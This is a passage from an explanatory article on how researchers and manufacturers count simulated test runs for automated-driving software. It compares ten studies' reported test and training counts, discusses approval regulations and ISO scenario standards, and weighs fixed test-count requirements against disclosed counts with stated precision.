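Invalid runs are easy to overlook because researchers usually remove them before reporting results. *Dynasto*, for instance, discards a collision if the adversary cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, because the driving software then had too little time to react. The simulator still had to run those cases. Simulators also fail during long experiments, so Sorokin and colleagues built a restart mechanism into SimFusion.

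Researchers repeat a single case to check whether the simulator gives the same result each time, and repeat a whole search to see how much its success depends on chance. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes experiments repeated ten times for the second reason. A developer who uses a published method doesn't have to run those ten searches again, but does have to repeat cases if the simulator is inconsistent. For MultiSim, which runs each test in two simulators, Sorokin and colleagues recommend choosing the number of repeats by trying several values in preliminary experiments, which also require runs.

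A full count also includes the number of candidates the tests came from and the distribution that produced the tests. The number of candidates shows how many scenarios the tests could have covered, and the distribution determines whether the runs can be used to estimate a failure rate. In the example, the adversary or its training produced all 5,700 runs, so the developer couldn't have used them in the failure-free formula even if the software had passed every one.

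The result also depends on how many software versions share the training. In the example, each version takes 700 runs for evaluation, repeats and invalid cases. If one trained adversary serves ten versions, the total is 12,000 runs instead of 100,000 for the grid, a reduction of 88%. If the developer has to retrain the adversary for each version but can keep the settings, the total is 39,000 and the reduction is 61%. Awasthi and colleagues argue that this kind of adversary must be retrained whenever the vehicle or its driving function changes, which they consider inefficient for development and approval. However, the traffic that Feng and colleagues trained also worked for a second simulated vehicle, though a developer can't assume this in advance.

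### Ten examples

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of where their tests came from in *SafePlanner*. They tested the planning module of Apollo, which divides driving into 14 scenes, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. In its code they found 80 possible transitions, including those from a scene to itself. They tested 30 of these, because their maps lacked the information needed for some transitions and others would have required changes to Apollo's configuration.

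They combined these transitions with 32 kinds of behaviour by one other vehicle to produce 712 starting scenarios. A guided search turned those into 20,635 test cases, of which 520 ended in a collision, an unexplained standstill or a failed mission. The researchers sorted the 520 into 156 distinct cases and traced them to 15 causes.

The search ran 20,635 cases to find 15 causes for engineers to fix, or about 1,400 runs per cause. The reduction from 80 transitions to 30 matters for judging coverage, because extra runs on the 30 would never reveal a fault that occurs only in the other 50. The number of failures per cause is a poor guide to danger. Failed turns at intersections accounted for 88 failures, while collisions with a stopped vehicle that Apollo had detected about 20 metres ahead accounted for only 2.

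The next table compares ten works on finding failures or reducing tests, half of them from 2025 or 2026. The works are hand-picked, so the table can't show how common any omission is in the field.

| Work | Amount of testing reported | Training or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 91,000 simulated runs in the basic experiment; 156 and 117 track tests | 60,000 time steps per training iteration |
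| Giamattei and colleagues | 4 hours per repetition; 720 hours for each of two studies | Within the 4 hours |
| Sorokin and colleagues, SimFusion | 2.5 to 6 hours per search; over 27,000 runs in all | 7.4 hours for one of the two driving systems |
| *Dynasto* | 4,000 runs per method | Adversary training, then a genetic search |
| Kim and colleagues | 20,635 runs | Included |
| Schütt and colleagues | About 400 runs | Included |
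| Awasthi and colleagues | Under 100 runs on average with three parameters | 15 initial runs, included |
| Warner and colleagues | 300 runs with the trained adversary | 1,000 runs |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 15 episodes | 750 episodes |
| Fraunhofer IESE, public pages | No figures | No figures |

Eight of the ten papers report a number of runs, one reports hours, and one reports no figure. A more common problem is that the most prominent number covers only part of the testing. For example, Nguyen and colleagues compared AVASTRA with random search over 15 episodes, which is 2% of the 765 used for training and evaluation together.

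Fraunhofer IESE writes in its flyer that the optimisation in FastLoop+AutoTestReduction keeps simulator testing efficient and helps to prove safety. Readers can't check either claim because the flyer doesn't include how many runs the tool took, what it was compared with or which failures it found. The institute may have measured these things but left them out, since the flyer is a short product description and not a research paper.

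### The training runs behind dense reinforcement learning

The 91,000 runs in the first row are the average number needed to reach the chosen precision. To calculate that average, Feng and colleagues carried out 3.15 million runs with the trained traffic and repeatedly sampled the results. A developer using the method wouldn't need those 3.15 million runs, which were done to measure its efficiency. The developer would still need to train the traffic, unless someone else had already trained suitable traffic.

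Feng and colleagues trained the network on a cluster with 500 processor cores. Each core collected 120 time steps of data per training iteration, or 60,000 steps across all cores. The article, excluding its supplement, doesn't give the number of iterations.

The amount of driving in 60,000 steps is also unclear. If each step is the usual tenth of a second, one iteration covers 100 minutes of traffic. At 30 metres per second, that is about 450 runs of 400 metres, so even 100 iterations would take only 45,000 runs.

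But dense learning collects data only in critical states, and in the basic experiment it left out 99.78% of all steps. If the 60,000 steps are all critical ones, the simulator had to run about 27 million steps to collect them, which is some 760 hours of traffic. One iteration would then take about 200,000 runs, more than twice the number needed for the evaluation.

| Training iterations | Reduction if the steps are ordinary | Reduction if the steps are critical |
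|---|---|---|
| 0 (evaluation only) | 2,100 times | 2,100 times |
| 1 | 2,100 times | 640 times |
| 10 | 2,000 times | 90 times |
| 100 | 1,400 times | 9 times |

These estimates are rough, and the iteration numbers are only illustrations. The saving for the first vehicle could be enormous or modest, depending on two facts about the training. For later vehicles that can use the same traffic, the saving is about the published figure.

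Training doesn't reduce the savings on the test track in the same way. Feng and colleagues trained the traffic for the track tests in digital copies of the two tracks, which took computing time but no track time. The figures 156 and 117 are therefore the right ones for judging how long the real car had to drive. A count of all the cases executed in the project would still include the simulated runs.

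### Hours, runs and the length of a run

Comparing methods over a fixed number of hours is fair if the learner's training counts toward those hours. In the MORLOT experiments, Giamattei and colleagues gave MORLOT and random search four hours each. MORLOT's four hours included the first 48 minutes, during which the learner reduced its share of random actions. Excluding the training would have given MORLOT an unfair advantage.

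Hours are harder to compare between studies because they depend on the computer. Giamattei and colleagues used a cloud machine with four processor cores and one graphics card, and a faster machine would fit more runs into four hours. At about five minutes per run, the 720 hours in their comparison correspond to about 8,600 runs. That total excludes the time they spent running MORLOT three more times on each route to measure how its tables grew.

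Run counts are hard to compare because runs differ in length. *Dynasto* gave each method 4,000 runs, about 83 times as many as the roughly 48 in a four-hour MORLOT repetition. But a run in *Dynasto* has at most 40 steps, while a MORLOT run can have 2,500. The upper limits are therefore much closer when counted in steps, at 160,000 for *Dynasto* and about 120,000 for MORLOT. Step counts are not directly comparable either, because *Dynasto* uses a simple two-dimensional simulator and MORLOT uses a detailed one that generates camera images.

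Either the total number of runs or the number of computationally demanding runs can mislead when reported alone, because a method can reduce the second while increasing the first. SimFusion needed 31% fewer runs in detailed simulators than a search that used only those simulators, but it also ran tests in simulators that need less computation. The averages for its three scenarios add up to 833 runs in total, compared with 750 for the other search, an increase of 11%.

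Published speed-ups mix the number of runs with the time per run. Sorokin and colleagues report that SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulators alone, and found each one up to three times faster. These figures can't be converted into a reduction in runs, because a method can find failures faster by choosing better cases or by running each case in less time. To separate the two effects, a reader needs the number of runs at each level of detail and the average time per run.

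### Why parts of the count are missing

One likely reason test counts are missing is that many researchers aim to find failures and judge a method by how many it finds. *From Research to Practice*, the review of testing in industry, offers some support for this. The review involved 21 practitioners from a car company and selected 17 papers on two questions about end-to-end driving systems, how to test them and whether the testing is complete. All 16 papers on the first question were about generating critical scenarios, and only one paper dealt with the second. This shows what the papers aim for, but the link to missing counts is an inference. A researcher who compares methods by the failures each finds within four hours can do so without counting runs, and may see no reason to report the number.

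Researchers may also leave out the computing time needed to produce the tests because they assume that simulation is fast. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a family of methods that make this assumption. They sample many cases in a fast simulator and don't include the computing time needed to generate them. The assumption can be reasonable for a simple simulator that takes a fraction of a second per run. It is much less reasonable for the detailed simulators in the SimFusion study, which needed tens of seconds to several minutes.

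Run times are well documented to vary, which is a good reason to give each method the same number of hours rather than the same number of runs. If one method uses short runs and another uses long ones, giving each 1,000 runs would favour the second. However, the studies don't show that researchers omit the number of runs for this reason. Researchers could report both, since a test program that records each result can also record the number of runs and the time each one took.

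A percentage reduction has a further problem, which is that nobody has run the full set. The tester simply chooses its size. For a cut-in with ten parameters, the same 300 tests give very different percentages:

| Values per parameter | Cases in the grid | Reduction with 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 70.7% |
| 3 | 59,049 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 9,765,625 | 99.997% |
| 9 | 3,486,784,401 | 99.99999% |

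The developer does the same work in every row and learns the same about the software. A percentage is informative only if the tester says how fine the grid was and why all of it would have needed to be run, while the number 300 doesn't depend on either.

Commercial secrecy may explain the lack of figures from companies, but the evidence is indirect. *From Research to Practice* notes that publications rarely describe how the industry tests, and it refers to its partner only as "the case company". Neither fact shows that the company keeps test counts secret. A supplier may also have no single number to publish, because the number of tests its tool saves depends on each customer's scenarios and software.

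Reporting a test count may also seem pointless without an agreed standard for "enough testing". Practitioners in the same review asked which coverage measures would define enough testing, and the review lists the choice of coverage targets as an open problem. This shows that the standard is missing, but not that its absence causes the missing counts. When five practitioners rated twelve questions for importance and urgency, the coverage question scored 2.8 out of 5, tied for the lowest. Testing end-to-end systems scored 4.4, and the credibility of simulators scored 4.2. With only five raters, these differences are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the company saw the size of its test set as its most pressing problem.

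Even an accurate test count is harder to interpret when the simulator gives inconsistent results. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a literature review, found simulation-related limitations in 51 of its studies (46%), including results that change between runs and a need for expensive hardware. If a paper reports 1,000 runs, readers need to know whether these were 1,000 different cases or 200 cases run five times each. Both may take the same amount of computing, but the first covers five times as many situations.

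### What approval rules and standards specify

Approval rules and scenario standards mostly specify kinds of situations and evidence, not a total number of test runs. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. According to Schütt and colleagues, the traffic scenarios in its minimum set apply only if they are relevant to the system's operational design domain. For some functions, the regulation itself defines the set.

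A minimum set of scenarios doesn't determine the number of runs, because a single required scenario, such as a cut-in, can contain 9.8 million concrete cases or far more. The manufacturer still has to decide which parameter values to test and how often. The regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible acceptance criterion for comparable transport services, but manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them.

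Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of representative driving without a death, according to the failure-free formula. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would need 3.4 years. The criterion would imply this amount for a claim based on driving alone, but the regulation does not require it. A manufacturer can instead combine tests with other evidence, but then has to show how the combined evidence supports the claim.

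Regulation No. 157 requires a lane-keeping system to pass track tests, which include staying in the lane, stopping for an obstacle and reacting to a vehicle that cuts in. The lane-keeping test must last at least five minutes. The technical service, an independent body that carries out tests for the approval authority, selects the parameters and can add further tests. Passing these minimum tests once can't establish a low failure rate.

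The global regulation that the United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 covers a wider range of automated driving systems. It requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A safety case can include the number of test runs, but that number adds little support unless the manufacturer also explains how it chose the runs and why they are sufficient.

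In ISO's series of standards on test scenarios, ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, and ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and deriving test cases from them. According to *Dynasto*, ISO 34502 defines 24 critical scenarios for motorways, 21 of which involve two vehicles. The researchers used four of these, in which the other vehicle starts the manoeuvre.

Kim and colleagues also started from ISO 34502 but arrived at 32 scenarios instead of 24. They combined eight positions around the automated car with nine manoeuvres, then kept only those of the 72 combinations that could endanger the car. The two lists divide traffic in different ways, so 24 and 32 can both be right. A rule that required "all the scenarios in the standard" would therefore leave room for disagreement about how many there are, even before anyone chose a parameter value.

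### What developers publish

Developers tend to publish distances rather than numbers of test cases. Waymo, for example, reports the autonomous miles its fleet has driven in service, not in a test campaign. In April 2020, it also said it had driven 15 billion miles in simulation.

A total of this kind shows that a company can simulate on a very large scale, but not how many different situations the software met, how many software versions shared the miles or how many runs failed. If a company split 15 billion miles equally among 1,000 versions, each version would have driven 15 million miles. Those 15 million miles could be the same 100,000 miles of scenarios driven 150 times.

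California has required companies that test automated vehicles on its roads to report disengagements, which occur when the automated system gives up control or a safety driver takes over. Feng and colleagues put the rate for advanced vehicles at about one disengagement per 50,000 miles, based on the reports for 2021. They acknowledge that critics consider this measure biased, but note that it was arguably the only public statistic covering different developers. A company can lower its rate by driving on easier roads or telling its safety drivers to wait longer before intervening. Zhang and colleagues consider miles driven and disengagement reports far from sufficient for reasoning about risk.

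Simulated test counts would have similar weaknesses if developers published them without context. A company that runs many easy cases would look more thorough than one that runs fewer, harder ones. Companies also differ in what they can run. Practitioners in *From Research to Practice* said that many of their scenarios were recordings they couldn't fully search or modify, and that their systems didn't yet support arbitrary large-scale simulation. If such a company generates few scenarios, that may reflect its software tools more than its care over safety.

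### The case against a required number

A regulator could require every manufacturer to run, say, a million simulations. At a minute per run, a thousand simulators would finish them in about 17 hours, so the requirement would be easy to meet. But a manufacturer could satisfy it without learning much, by running a million slight variations of one harmless cut-in or by choosing merges in which the vehicles would never have met anyway.

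The number of runs needed also depends on the method. A fixed requirement of 3 million runs would suit a tester who draws cut-ins at random to show a failure rate below one in a million. A tester with a good importance sampler needs fewer runs, so the same requirement would create unnecessary work and remove much of the incentive to develop better methods. A requirement based on importance sampling would be far too low for random testing.

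Manufacturers could also adjust their software to pass a fixed list of cases without making it safer in other situations. Regulation No. 157 reduces this risk on the test track by letting the technical service choose the parameters. In simulated tests, the authority could reduce it by drawing new cases at random after the manufacturer has submitted the software.

For these reasons, it makes more sense to require a result with a stated precision, such as a failure rate below a given limit with 95% confidence. The method and the limit then determine the number of runs. This approach depends on a good exposure distribution and a credible simulator, so part of the dispute would move from the number of runs to the choice of distribution and simulator. A manufacturer could make the result look better by choosing a favourable version of either.

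Minimum numbers of tests still have some advantages. An authority can check a number more easily than a long safety argument, and a minimum for each type of situation would prevent a manufacturer from treating a single encounter with a pedestrian as proof that the car avoids pedestrians. Even 59 random cases of each type, enough to bound the failure rate at 5%, would reveal software that often fails.

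Requiring manufacturers to disclose their counts would avoid most of the problems of a fixed number. For each software version, a manufacturer could give the authority the number of candidates, training runs, repeats, invalid runs and final runs, along with the sampling distribution and computing time. The authority could then work out which runs support a claim about the failure rate and which only helped to find faults. The manufacturer wouldn't have to publish its scenarios, so it could still protect legitimate commercial secrets. Disclosure would add some paperwork, but a manufacturer that wants to use simulated runs as evidence has to keep records of them anyway.
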